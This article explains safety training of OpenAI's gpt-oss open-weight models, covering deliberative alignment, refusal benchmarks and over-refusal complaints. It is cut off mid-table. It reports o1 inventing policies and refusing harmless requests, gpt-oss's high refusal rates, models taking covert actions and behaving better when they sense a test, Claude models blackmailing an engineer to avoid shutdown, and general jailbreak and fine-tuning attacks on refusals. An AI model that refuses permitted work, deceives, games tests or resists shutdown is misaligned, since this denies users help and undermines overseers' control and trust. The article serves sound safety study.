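# Safety training of OpenAI's gpt-oss open-weight reasoning models

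## What are the gpt-oss models, and why does open release change safety training?

gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b are language models that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released on 5 August 2025. Both are reasoning models: before they answer, they write out working for themselves. Both are also open-weight models, which means that OpenAI published their weights, the billions of numbers that training sets and that determine what a model writes. Anyone can download those numbers, run them and alter them. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the document that came with the release, the larger model has 116.8 billion parameters (another word for weights) and the smaller one 20.9 billion. They read and write text only. The licence is Apache 2.0, a standard permissive software licence that allows commercial use, modification and redistribution. OpenAI's *USAGE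 POLICY* for the models adds two sentences, and the only duty in them is to "comply with all applicable law".

The models need less computation and memory than their names suggest. Each layer contains sub-networks called "experts" (128 in the larger model, 32 in the smaller), and a router picks four of them for each token (a word or a piece of one). The larger model therefore uses only about 5.1 billion of its parameters for each token. OpenAI also stored most of the weights at low precision, 4.25 bits each, which reduces the larger download to about 61 gibibytes and the smaller to about 13. gpt-oss-120b fits on a single 80-gigabyte data-centre chip, and gpt-oss-20b needs 16 gigabytes of memory. Hugging Face, which hosts the weights, notes in *Welcome GPT OSS, the new open-source model family from OpenAI!* (2025) that many consumer graphics cards have that much. Someone with a good gaming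 PC can therefore run the smaller model without an OpenAI account.

Whoever runs the models can set their reasoning effort to low, medium or high. In OpenAI's tests on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the larger model scored 50.4% on low effort and 92.5% on high, without tools. Higher effort takes more time and computation because the model reasons for longer.

The gpt-oss models were roughly as capable as o3-mini and o4-mini, two small reasoning models that OpenAI had released earlier in 2025. OpenAI's launch announcement, *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), puts gpt-oss-120b near o4-mini and gpt-oss-20b near o3-mini. The research group Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one index, rates gpt-oss-120b lower, at 140.8 points, compared with 141.6 for o3-mini and 146.9 for o4-mini. Both of those scores fall within the margin of error for gpt-oss-120b. The same table gives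 145.8 to a Qwen model from the Chinese company Alibaba, whose weights came out eleven days before OpenAI's, so gpt-oss-120b was probably not the strongest open model even on its first day. The best open-weight models of late 2026 are far stronger. They trail the best closed models by four months on average, according to a May 2026 estimate in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, and by six to seven months in cybersecurity, according to an October estimate.

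### The basic terms

Reuters' *OpenAI plans to release open-weight language model in coming months* (2025) explains that open weights let developers analyse and adapt a model, while open source would also give them the source code, training data and methods. A hospital could run gpt-oss-20b on its own server, which would keep patient letters on site, and train it further on its own house style. But it could not rebuild the model from scratch, because OpenAI did not release the training data or code, as Engadget's *OpenAI's first new open-weight LLMs in six years are here* explained on release day.

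Training such a model begins with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token in a text. OpenAI pretrained the gpt-oss models on trillions of tokens, with an emphasis on science, mathematics and code. After pretraining, a model can continue a text but has no consistent way of responding to requests. It learns one in the later stages, together called post-training, of which OpenAI names two.

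In supervised fine-tuning, trainers collect requests paired with good answers, such as a question about descaling a kettle and a clear reply, and adjust the model's weights to make those answers more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model might attempt an algebra problem many times. A grader scores each attempt, and training makes whatever led to high scores more likely. Nobody needs to write out the ideal solution, as long as the grader can recognise a good one.

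A reasoning model's chain of thought is the reasoning it writes before its answer. OpenAI's launch post includes a harmless example. The developer's instructions forbid the word "5" in any form and tell the model to use a random decimal between 4 and 5 if it needs one. A user then asks the model to count to five. In its chain of thought, the model considers several possible endings and uses the forbidden word freely. The reply that the user sees counts up to four and ends with "about 4.9".

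A refusal is a reply that declines a request. For example, gpt-oss should refuse to help someone secretly read a partner's messages. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get around refusals, such as a reworded version of that request that gets the model to give the help it was trained to withhold. OpenAI taught gpt-oss to refuse during post-training, using deliberative alignment, a method that trains a model to reason over written safety policies before it answers. This learned behaviour is stored in the same weights as the model's ability to do algebra, and the download contains no separate mechanism to enforce refusals.

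### From GPT-2 to August 2025

Before gpt-oss, OpenAI's last open-weight language model was GPT-2, released in 2019. In between, it published other kinds of models, such as the speech recogniser Whisper, but kept its language models on its own servers. It considered releasing another open-weight language model in 2022 but did not. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about language models, reproduces an email made public in the *Musk v. Altman* lawsuit. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the board in the email, dated 1 October 2022, that he wanted to release a model roughly as capable as GPT-3 that could run on consumer hardware, and to do so before a competitor did. One reason he gave was that such a release "helps discourage others from releasing similarly-powerful models".

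By early 2025 Altman's tone had changed. Asked on Reddit about releasing weights, he said in a reply that Willison also quotes that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history". He added that not everyone at the company agreed and that the question was not its highest priority. On 31 March he announced an open-weight reasoning model for "the coming months". In the post, which Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is planning on launching its first open-weight model in years* (2025) quotes, he promised the usual tests under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its procedure for tracking severe risks, and then "extra work given that we know this model will be modified post-release". Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, made the commercial case in a statement that Willison (2025) quotes, saying that startups and developers wanted to fine-tune models for special tasks, run them on their own premises and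 keep full control of their data.

OpenAI then delayed the release twice. Altman put off the first date, in June, because of a research result he described as "unexpected and quite amazing", not because of safety, according to Tech.co's *OpenAI Delays Open-Weight AI Model for 'Something Amazing'* (2025). On Friday 11 July, with the launch due the following week, he wrote that OpenAI needed time "to run additional safety tests and review high-risk areas", and gave no new date. BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again* reproduces the post, including his explanation that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back". Aidan Clark, a research leader at OpenAI, also said "This one can't be deprecated", as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025).

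The wait lasted a little over three weeks, until 5 August. Altman did not specify the tests in his post. In the model card, OpenAI says that two Chinese models, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, came out while it was comparing biological capabilities, and that it added them to the comparison. The second is probably the Qwen model that Epoch AI dates to 25 July. If so, the testing was still going on less than two weeks before the release.

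### What OpenAI gave up with the weights

A hypothetical jailbreak shows why Altman and Clark worried about permanence. Suppose somebody finds a prompt that gets a model to explain dangerous chemistry, and it works equally well on a model inside ChatGPT and on gpt-oss.

ChatGPT runs on computers that OpenAI controls, so a second program can screen both the prompt and the reply and block either one. OpenAI's *Usage Policies* (2025), which govern the models that it serves itself, refer to automated and manual monitoring for violations. Users who break the rules may lose access, according to ConductAtlas's summary of those policies. If a new prompt gets past the model's safety training, OpenAI can retrain the model and give every user the repaired version at once. It can also take the model offline if nothing else works.

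With gpt-oss, the same prompt runs on the user's own machine. OpenAI confirms on its help page that it does not receive the data people send to copies they host themselves, unless they choose to share it. OpenAI therefore has no traffic to filter and no user account to close. It could publish a repaired version, but the old files would still work, and a person who wants the jailbreak to work has no reason to upgrade. OpenAI could also delete its own copy of the weights, but the Apache licence would still let others distribute theirs.

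Cloud companies that offer gpt-oss as a paid service can still exercise some control by filtering requests or closing accounts, as OpenAI does for models it serves itself. But a host's rules apply only to its customers, and anyone who dislikes them can move to another host or download the files. OpenAI has a web form for reporting gpt-oss output that violates its policies, but it can't fix the problem in copies that other people hold.

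The difference has grown more important as models have improved. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI classed one of its own models as the first to reach its Critical threshold for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI tied that model's release to stronger safeguards, which it can do because it runs the service. The British government's AI Security Institute treats the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders to act before similar cyber capabilities become available without the same safeguards. The institute put that lag at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

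Open release makes safety training more important but easier to undo. In a served model, refusals are one of several safeguards, and the company can fix them quickly if they fail. In an open model, they are almost the only safeguard the developer can contribute, and it has to finish them before release. OpenAI states in the model card that determined attackers could fine-tune gpt-oss to get past its refusals or "directly optimize for harm", so it tested altered copies of the larger model before publishing the original.

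Filtering the pretraining data is another protection that remains after the weights are released. OpenAI removed some harmful material, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, using filters it had built for an earlier model, GPT-4o. Training away the model's refusals does not restore the removed material, though a well-equipped person could supply similar material in further training.

Safety training still determines how an open model responds to the many people who run it unmodified, even if it cannot stop a determined user from getting around it. Open models differ in what they decline. When CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, assessed the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 in 2026, it found that the model's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than those of the American models it used for reference.

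### A model card, and the work left to developers

OpenAI usually publishes a "system card" with a major model, but it called the gpt-oss document a "model card". A system includes everything around the model, such as filters, monitoring and account rules. OpenAI explained that a wide range of other parties will build and maintain the systems that use gpt-oss and will make their own decisions about keeping them safe, so in this document it can only give assurances about the model itself.

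Developers who want the protections that OpenAI builds into its own products must in some cases add extra safeguards themselves. They must filter or summarise the raw chain of thought before showing it to users, since it can contain invented facts and language that OpenAI's safety policies would not allow in an answer. They also have to handle the models' message format correctly, which includes removing the chain of thought from earlier turns of a conversation. If a jailbreak works on the models, developers can fine-tune their own copy to resist it, which customers of a closed model can seldom do, but this does not protect anyone else's copy. OpenAI offers no hands-on help or debugging for set-ups that it does not host.

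The launch post is more optimistic on this point than the model card. In the post, OpenAI tells developers that they are getting "the same safety standards as our recent proprietary models", based on gpt-oss's scores on internal safety benchmarks. That may be a fair description of the model's own answers in those tests, but it isn't true of the whole product, because the proprietary models come with OpenAI's filters and monitoring and gpt-oss is a set of files without them.

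## How does a model learn to reason over written safety policies?

OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment in December 2024 as the safety training method for its o-series reasoning models, beginning with o1. The model learns the text of OpenAI's safety policies, the written rules on which requests to answer and which to refuse, so that it can recall them when it reasons. *Deliberative alignment* (2024) gives two reasons for the new method. Earlier models had to answer immediately, even when a request was difficult, and they had to infer the rules from large sets of labelled examples because they never saw the rules themselves.

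### The four steps

A user might ask, "I've lost the key to my bike lock. How can I get it off?" Most people who ask this own the bike, but a thief could type the same words. Suppose the policy on illicit behaviour forbids the model from helping with theft, but requires it to answer ordinary practical questions when nothing suggests that the property belongs to someone else.

OpenAI starts with a reasoning model trained only to be helpful, on tasks such as mathematics or programming, with no examples that show it when to refuse. Asked about the bike lock, this model explains how to remove it, even if the user mentions that the bike is a neighbour's. This is a good starting point because the model will next write its own safety examples, and with no habit of refusing, it has only the policy to guide it. If it already tended to refuse anything that sounds like crime, that habit would probably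 show up in the examples.

In the second step, OpenAI produces the examples from prompts labelled by safety category, such as privacy or illicit behaviour. It puts the policy for that category into the system prompt, a block of instructions that comes before the user's message, and has the helpful model respond. The record for the bike lock now contains the policy, the question, a chain of thought and an answer. In the chain of thought, the model might note that the policy forbids help with theft, that this user describes their own lock, and that the rule on practical questions therefore applies. It then helps the user, and perhaps suggests a locksmith.

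A reward model that is also given the policy scores these attempts. It should give a low score to an attempt that refused simply because locks and theft often go together. OpenAI discards the low-scoring attempts. People don't write the reasoning or the answers, so this filter has to catch misreadings of the policy. OpenAI then deletes the policy from the prompt, leaving the question, a chain of thought that refers to a rule, and the answer.

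In the third step, supervised fine-tuning changes the weights so that the model is likely to produce the chain of thought and the answer when given only the question. The helpful model had generated both from the question and the policy together. Because the chain of thought refers to a rule that is not in the question, the model can reproduce it reliably only if its weights have come to store the rule. Researchers call this context distillation. It also saves time and computation later, because the prompt no longer has to include the policy. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) point out in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* that a model that needs a comprehensive policy in every prompt responds more slowly and may still miss the relevant passage.

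The fourth step is reinforcement learning. The model answers safety-related questions without being given the policy, and the reward model, which still has the policy, scores each attempt. In the bike lock example, an answer that helps the owner scores well, while a refusal or an answer that adds tips on avoiding attention scores badly. This step can teach the model more than imitation can, because it can also strengthen good reasoning that was absent from the second step's examples.

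### How it differs from learning from labels

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual method before o1, people compare or grade a model's replies. A labeller who knows the policy might see a refusal and a helpful answer to the bike-lock question and choose the helpful answer. A reward model learns to predict such choices, and the language model learns to write replies that the reward model scores highly. The policy influences the labeller, but its text is never given to the language model. One choice doesn't show whether the labeller preferred the reply because the user owned the lock or because the reply was friendlier. Separating the two explanations takes many more examples, and even then the model may learn the wrong one.

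Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, gives much of the labeller's job to a model that judges replies against written principles. According to OpenAI, the original version used the principles only to generate training labels, so the trained model again learned from the labels without seeing the principles. In *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec*, the blogger Scott Alexander describes the newer method as "constitutional AI + chain of thought". That summary is useful, but it omits the removal of the policy from the prompt, which forces the model to remember it.

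OpenAI also wanted to depend less on human labellers. In the full paper on the method, which the Chinese-language post *LLMs之o3* reprints in part, Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI argue that as models improve, fewer people have the expertise to judge their answers, so safety training that relies on such people becomes harder to scale. Deliberative alignment needs a policy and a set of categorised prompts. Models do the rest, and people evaluate the result.

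### The o1 results

In the o1 system card, OpenAI (2024) compared o1 with GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model. Each score below is the share of responses that passed, so higher is better.

| Test | What counts as a pass | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard refusal set | No disallowed content | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Challenging refusal set | No disallowed content | 0.713 | 0.92 |
| Toxic conversations from WildChat | No disallowed content | 0.945 | 0.98 |
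| XSTest | Answers a harmless request | 0.924 | 0.94 |
| Text-and-image set | No disallowed content | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Text-and-image set | Answers a harmless request | 0.48 | 0.96 |

XSTest is a public set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill (stop) a Python process. The finished o1 model improved only slightly on GPT-4o there, and it refused more harmless questions than an earlier preview version, which scored 0.976. The large gain on text came in the challenging refusal set, where GPT-4o had produced disallowed content in more than a quarter of cases.

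To test resistance to jailbreaks, OpenAI used StrongREJECT, an academic benchmark that applies known jailbreak techniques to harmful requests. The metric, goodness@0.1, measures how safe the model's responses are to the most effective 10% of techniques for each request, so a model scores poorly if even a few techniques work on it. In OpenAI's published chart, the o1 models had the best combination of StrongREJECT and XSTest scores compared with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. All of these models are now old, and the chart is mainly useful for understanding why OpenAI kept using the method.

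OpenAI called the result a Pareto improvement because o1 produced less harmful content and refused fewer harmless requests. This is true of the text scores, but with images, o1 produced disallowed content slightly more often than GPT-4o, though it refused far fewer harmless requests.

Comparing o1 with GPT-4o can't isolate the effect of deliberative alignment, because the two models differ in many other ways. Ablations are more informative, because they leave out part of the training to see what it contributed. Guan and colleagues report that fine-tuning on the policy-based reasoning gave the model a strong initial tendency to reason about safety, which reinforcement learning then refined. They also found that the training carried over to safety scenarios unlike those it had covered.

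A model that recalls policies from memory can also recall rules that don't exist. OpenAI ran a deception monitor over about 100,000 responses from o1-preview. In 91 of them (0.09%), the monitor detected the model inventing a policy and then withholding information because of it. In one published example, a user wanted a study plan for an application to a university in China. The model's chain of thought drifted from admissions essays to academic cheating and then to the conclusion that it should not write the text, and the model refused outright. The monitor wasn't designed to detect mistaken refusals, so 0.09% shouldn't be read as the rate at which o1 misremembered its policies.

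### Objections to the method

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, thinks deliberative alignment works well for everyday refusals. But he writes in *On Deliberative Alignment* that as a company's main alignment strategy it "would scare the hell out of me". He argues that obeying written rules is different from acting as the people who wrote them would want. A capable system could follow every rule to the letter and still do harm that nobody had thought to forbid. The method also does nothing to help developers write an adequate set of rules.

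Mowshowitz is also uneasy about the circular training, in which a model writes the examples, a model grades them, and the results train a model. If the starting model misunderstands something important, or has goals that its developers don't want, the process could entrench the fault. He adds that a model that suspects it is in training might behave well to protect its existing goals.

Alexander partly answers the worry about circularity with an analogy. The occultist Aleister Crowley trained himself to stop using the word "I" by cutting himself with a razor whenever he said it. This worked because he could already recognise the word and only had to change his behaviour. Similarly, a model that can pass university mathematics tests can probably read a content policy well enough to grade itself against it. This argument is good where the rule is clear, as it is for most of what a chatbot should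 refuse, but much weaker where the grader and the model it is training misread a rule in the same way. OpenAI checks the finished model against human judgements, but Mowshowitz expects those checks to catch roughly the same problems that older methods caught.

The disagreement is partly about how far the method could apply. The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder says new AI safety approach may apply to AGI* quotes an OpenAI co-founder as saying that the work "may apply to AGI and beyond", AGI being AI that can do most things as well as people can. Guan and colleagues are more cautious in their paper, warning that advanced models could develop goals of their own and that progress in alignment may not keep pace with progress in capabilities. For gpt-oss, OpenAI used the method for the narrower purpose of teaching refusals and obedience to ranked instructions.

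Mowshowitz's point about the jailbreak tests applies to that narrower use. The tests used techniques designed for models without deliberative alignment, so high scores don't show how well a model would resist attackers who study its reasoning and design prompts around it. He notes that OpenAI's researchers knew this.

Another problem Alexander raises is that a model whose reasoning affects its score might learn to write reasoning that looks good. He compares this to pupils whose history teacher graded their reflections on how they had done their homework. They wrote about seeking out original sources when they had used Wikipedia. According to Astral Codex Ten, OpenAI tried to limit this risk by selecting chains of thought for quality only when it prepared the fine-tuning data, not during reinforcement learning. This removes the strongest incentive to fake the reasoning, but the model still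 begins by imitating reasoning that a judge has approved. Showing how far a model's stated reasoning causes its refusals requires separate evidence.

Another criticism, made in *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026), is that policies written like legal code can make a model too strict or brittle, and so less helpful. The paper proposes adding worked cases, much as courts use precedents to interpret a statute. In its tests, this made models safer and less likely to refuse harmless requests.

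In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, OpenAI researchers Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) later criticised the training because the prompts used to generate examples allowed the model only to comply or refuse. This works poorly when a request has both innocent and harmful uses. They gave o3, a later model with this training, two versions of a technical question about igniting a firework material from a distance. Both sought the same information, but o3 fully answered the neutrally worded version and refused the blunter one. Its response depended on the user's apparent intention, which a change of wording can hide.

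Their replacement keeps most of the deliberative alignment procedure but adds a middle course, in which the model gives general help and leaves out the dangerous details. It also changes the score in reinforcement learning to

*reward = helpfulness × safety*,

where both factors run from 0 to 1. A seriously unsafe answer earns nothing, however helpful it is. A curt refusal earns little because its helpfulness is low, but a refusal that explains itself and offers a safe alternative can score well. Someone who asks how to open "a bike lock", without mentioning whose it is, might then get general advice and a suggestion to take proof of purchase to a locksmith.

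To test the change, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, one with the old safety training and one with the new. They used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, with four responses to each. The new version was safer on requests with both innocent and harmful uses, and about equally safe on clearly benign and clearly malicious ones. This is better evidence than the comparison of o1 with GPT-4o, because only the safety training differed. OpenAI built the new approach into GPT-5. The paper is dated 11 August 2025, six days after the gpt-oss release.

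### Does the training carry over to new situations?

A content policy can anticipate requests about locks and fireworks, but it is harder to find out whether a model will still apply what it has learned in unfamiliar situations. OpenAI tested this with Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, and published the results in *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025). They looked at covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. In ordinary use, for example, a coding assistant might claim to have fixed a program when it hasn't.

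The researchers wrote a short specification that forbade covert actions and strategic deception. It also required the model to report violations, treat doubtful cases as violations and refuse any task it could not do honestly. They then used deliberative alignment to train versions of o3 and o4-mini on this text. Different researchers built the test environments, more than 180 across 26 evaluations, separately from the training environments. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini.

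Deception fell much less, from 31.4% to 14.2%, on conversations that resembled ordinary ChatGPT use. OpenAI cautions that the two measurements use different methods and says it doesn't fully understand the gap. One possible explanation is that the models could tell when somebody was testing them. Covert actions became more common when the researchers removed remarks about being in a test from the chain of thought, and rarer when they added such remarks. The training had also made the models more aware of tests, so the thirtyfold reduction probably overstates the improvement. The result on realistic conversations seems a safer guide to the method's effect in everyday use.

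In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) found evidence that teaching a model reasons works better than teaching it behaviour alone. They studied fictional workplace dilemmas in which Claude models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. They first fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which the model turned down similar temptations. This reduced the rate of bad behaviour across three such tests only from 22% to 15%.

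They then added instructions about ethics and openness to the system prompt while generating the examples, and removed the instructions before training. This is the same basic technique as in deliberative alignment. The model behaved properly in both sets of examples, but in the second set it more often explained how its values applied to the choice. Training on the best version of the second set reduced the rate to about 3%.

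A dataset even less similar to the test worked better still. In it, the user rather than Claude faces an ethical dilemma, and asks Claude for advice. Training on three million tokens of these conversations worked as well as training on about 85 million tokens of examples modelled on the test, and the resulting model also did better in a broader audit of its behaviour. The quality of the reasoning mattered a great deal. Claude had rewritten each answer using the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, and when the researchers skipped this step, the rate of bad behaviour rose from about 1% to 19%.

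These experiments support the principle behind OpenAI's method more than the method itself. Kutasov and colleagues turned off Claude's private reasoning in these datasets, so the model gave its reasons in the visible answer. Their main tests also measured whether the model would do something harmful on its own initiative, whereas OpenAI chiefly wanted gpt-oss to refuse harmful requests from users.

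Models trained on the content of Claude's constitution recalled it better, and made less up, when the training text was ordinary documents rather than the same content rewritten as conversations. Deliberative alignment, OpenAI's procedure, teaches policies through responses to prompts, which may be part of why o1 sometimes cited rules that didn't exist. This connection is a guess, but OpenAI could test it.

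*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) also used documents, training models on synthetic texts about a specification before the usual alignment fine-tuning. Two models with identical fine-tuning could end up with different values if the earlier documents had discussed different specifications. Examples of good behaviour leave room for interpretation, and what a model has already learned about the rules affects how it interprets them.

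### What OpenAI disclosed about gpt-oss

OpenAI said very little about how it applied deliberative alignment to gpt-oss. In one sentence of the model card, it says it used the method to teach the models to refuse a wide range of content, resist jailbreaks and follow the instruction hierarchy, which sets whose instructions take priority when they conflict. It briefly repeats this in the section on adversarial training. In the card's abstract, OpenAI adds that the models learned through "large-scale distillation and reinforcement learning". Distillation means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model.

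OpenAI did not publish the policy text, the prompts, the generated reasoning or the reward model's scores, and it did not name the teacher model. Without published ablations, nobody outside the company can say how gpt-oss would have behaved without deliberative alignment. The models' refusal scores are close to those of o4-mini, which is consistent with similar training but doesn't establish it. Gpt-oss could also have learned some refusals from ordinary distillation examples, if the teacher that supplied them had its own safety training.

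Pathmanathan and Huang studied distillation by having strong reasoning models write policy-based reasoning and then training smaller models on it, in combinations of seven teachers and six students. A bigger or safer teacher did not always produce a safer student. The students also kept some unsafe behaviour from before the training. When a student answered a prompt unsafely, it would often answer the same prompt safely on another try. In a significant share of these failures, more than half of eight attempts were safe.

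Pathmanathan and Huang compared each trained student with the same model before training, using the internal numbers that the two versions computed for a given answer. These numbers were more alike for unsafe answers than for safe ones. The training seems to have moved the model away from its old behaviour most of the time, while leaving that behaviour available. The researchers therefore generated eight answers to each prompt and kept the one on which the two versions differed most. Successful attacks fell by 28% to 35% on average across three benchmarks, and the approach still helped after reinforcement learning. However, scores also fell by about 8% on a mathematics test and 11% on a general knowledge test.

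Pathmanathan and Huang's largest student model had 14 billion parameters, and they used public data and their own policies, so their numbers don't transfer to gpt-oss. But they found some evidence that safety training can leave part of the earlier model intact. This may also apply to gpt-oss, since OpenAI's method starts with a model that will help with anything.

It is also unclear whether gpt-oss learned the older approach of either complying or refusing, or the middle course that OpenAI adopted for GPT-5. The model card describes teaching the models to refuse, which suggests the older approach, but OpenAI doesn't say which it used. OpenAI does say that it put no direct optimisation pressure on the chain of thought in either model. Since deliberative alignment includes fine-tuning on selected chains of thought, OpenAI presumably means that it did not score the reasoning during reinforcement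 learning. Anyone who runs gpt-oss can read its full reasoning and look for traces of the unpublished policies.

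## How well do the released models refuse, and do they refuse too much?

OpenAI ran three tests of whether the finished gpt-oss models would produce content that its policies forbid. The models did about as well as o4-mini or better on most of the scores in the model card. But none of the tests measures whether the models also refuse harmless questions, which was one of users' first complaints about gpt-oss.

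### The three tests

The oldest test, the Standard Disallowed Content Evaluations, consists of fairly straightforward requests for forbidden material, such as hateful text or advice on committing a crime. A language model grades each reply against the relevant OpenAI policy. The metric, not_unsafe, is the share of replies in which the grader finds no unsafe content. Refusals and answers that stay within the policy both pass, so the metric doesn't measure how often the model refuses.

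OpenAI describes this test as saturated, meaning that recent models score so close to the maximum that the test can no longer show which is safer. Both gpt-oss models, o4-mini and the older GPT-4o scored 1.000 on violent illicit advice and 0.996 on hateful content. The lowest score for either gpt-oss model was gpt-oss-20b's 0.947 on one category of personal data. OpenAI said it would soon stop publishing results from this test.

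The Production Benchmarks replaced an earlier test set. OpenAI had introduced them a few weeks before gpt-oss with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks on the web. Their conversations are closer to what real users write. Most run over several turns, and the harmful request can be harder to spot. For instance, a user might ask how a shop's refund policy works, then what its receipts look like, and finally ask for a receipt for something they never bought. The first two requests are ordinary, but the model has to recognize that the third could be used for fraud. OpenAI made the benchmarks difficult on purpose so that scores would have room to improve.

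| Test and category | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | o4-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard: violent illicit advice | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Production: non-violent illicit advice | 0.692 | 0.656 | 0.658 | 0.573 |
| Production: violent illicit advice | 0.817 | 0.744 | 0.845 | 0.633 |
| Production: harassment and threats | 0.832 | 0.819 | 0.695 | 0.745 |
| Production: self-harm instructions | 0.910 | 0.899 | 0.901 | 0.735 |
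| Production: simple average of all 11 categories | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.81 |

According to OpenAI, both gpt-oss models tend to "significantly outperform" o4-mini on the Production Benchmarks. This is fair for the larger model, which scored higher in nine of the eleven categories, tied in one and lost narrowly on violent illicit advice. It is generous for gpt-oss-20b, which scored higher in seven categories and lower in four. Three of those four differences were tiny, but the smaller model was ten points behind on violent illicit advice. It is also the model that people can run on a gaming PC, where no hosting company filters its output. OpenAI doesn't say how many conversations each category contains, so readers can't calculate a margin of error, and differences of a point or two may be due to chance.

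For the third test, OpenAI inserted known jailbreaks from the StrongReject benchmark into requests from its refusal tests and used the same graders. Across four categories, gpt-oss-120b scored between 0.979 and 0.993, gpt-oss-20b between 0.960 and 0.982, and o4-mini between 0.974 and 0.991.

These numbers are higher than they would have been under the method OpenAI used for o1. That method counted only the most effective techniques for each request, while the gpt-oss card appears to give the share of all attempts that the model resisted. A model that resisted 19 out of 20 techniques but always failed against the other one would score 0.95 on the newer measure. It would score much lower on the older measure, which better reflects the risk from an attacker because an attacker needs only one technique that works.

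gpt-oss-120b resisted about 98% of the StrongReject jailbreaks for non-violent crime, yet produced something unsafe in 31% of the production conversations about non-violent illicit advice. This is probably because known jailbreaks combine a plainly forbidden request with a trick that the developer has had time to train against, whereas in the production conversations the model may not recognise that the request is harmful. High StrongReject scores are also weak evidence that the models will resist new techniques, which users found soon after the release. Nor do they show whether a user can override a developer's instructions, a test on which both models did worse than o4-mini.

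### What 0.692 means, and what it leaves out

In the non-violent illicit category, gpt-oss-120b scored 0.692, which means it would write something unsafe in 308 of 1,000 similar conversations. That number would be 344 for gpt-oss-20b, 342 for o4-mini and 427 for GPT-4o.

OpenAI chose hard conversations in which the user wants something forbidden, so this score is not a failure rate for ordinary use. If one in every 1,000 conversations on a service resembled them, gpt-oss-120b would give unsafe advice of this kind in about three of every 10,000 conversations. The actual share of such conversations would vary a lot between, say, a homework app and an anonymous chat site, and nobody can measure it for copies on private machines. The score also ignores severity, so one careless sentence that breaks the policy counts as much as a full set of instructions.

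A more serious limitation is that not_unsafe can't detect over-refusal, which means refusing a request that the policy allows. A program that answered every message with "I can't help with that" would be useless, yet it would score 1.000 on all three tests and beat every model in the table. Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI acknowledged this problem in a post published two days after the gpt-oss release, writing that "a model can be safe if it refuses everything".

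The usual remedy is to run a second test on harmless requests. *PsychoSafe* (2026), a paper on training models to word their refusals with more psychological care, uses XSTest for this. XSTest has 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous and 200 unsafe prompts built on the same sentence patterns, so a model can't do well on both sets by reacting to alarming words. OpenAI had published XSTest scores for o1, but the gpt-oss model card contains no over-refusal test.

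### Complaints from early users

Users began to complain within days of the release. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News* collects early reactions, including one from a user who reported typing in lyrics from "Gangsta's Paradise" and being unable to get the model to name the song. The model was apparently avoiding reproducing copyrighted text, and its reasoning went through one wrong song after another. Another user called the model "VERY safe" and complained that it contained little besides safety and science benchmarks.

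Mowshowitz thought strict refusals were a natural choice for an open model. People who have the weights can attack its refusals in more ways, so a developer can either make the refusals stricter than usual, which annoys everyone else, or accept that they will fail early. OpenAI has not said that it made gpt-oss stricter for this reason.

In a round-up of reactions, VentureBeat cited SpeechMap, a test of how often models comply with requests for disallowed, biased or politically sensitive text. gpt-oss-120b complied with fewer than 40% of the requests, which put it near the bottom of comparable open models. This figure doesn't measure over-refusal, because the test mixes requests that most people would want a chatbot to answer with others that OpenAI's policies probably forbid.

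### How often they refuse ordinary and sensitive questions

The largest measurement on everyday prompts comes from a competitor, Reflection AI. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how its own open-weight model, Beam, and twelve others responded to the same 100,000 prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. The company drew single English messages at random after removing duplicates and very long prompts. A language model sorted the replies into answers, refusals, requests for clarification and "pivots", in which the model gives some other kind of help instead.

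gpt-oss-120b refused 4.3% of the prompts, the highest rate of the thirteen models. The lowest rate was 1.7%. In a sample of this size, the difference amounts to about 2,600 extra refusals.

The 4,300 refusals aren't all mistakes. The collection's publishers had removed toxic conversations, but Reflection AI warns that some harmful prompts probably remain, so a refusal rate of zero would not be ideal. The grader also makes errors. It agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 91.5% of 600 replies to more sensitive requests. The difference between gpt-oss-120b's 4.3% and the next model's 4.2% is therefore meaningless, and the next model is the more reluctant of the two if pivots are also counted. The difference between 4.3% and 1.7% is harder to dismiss, because every model received the same prompts and the same grader judged them.

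A high refusal rate on ordinary prompts might be a side effect of refusing harmful prompts more often. Reflection AI's other main test, which can be used to check this, contains 100 human-written conversations in each of 15 categories of harm. In about half of the conversations, the user tries to work around the model's refusals. The table gives simple averages across the categories for some of the models.

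| Open-weight model | Harmful requests refused or redirected | Ordinary WildChat prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Beam | 88.9% | 2.3% |
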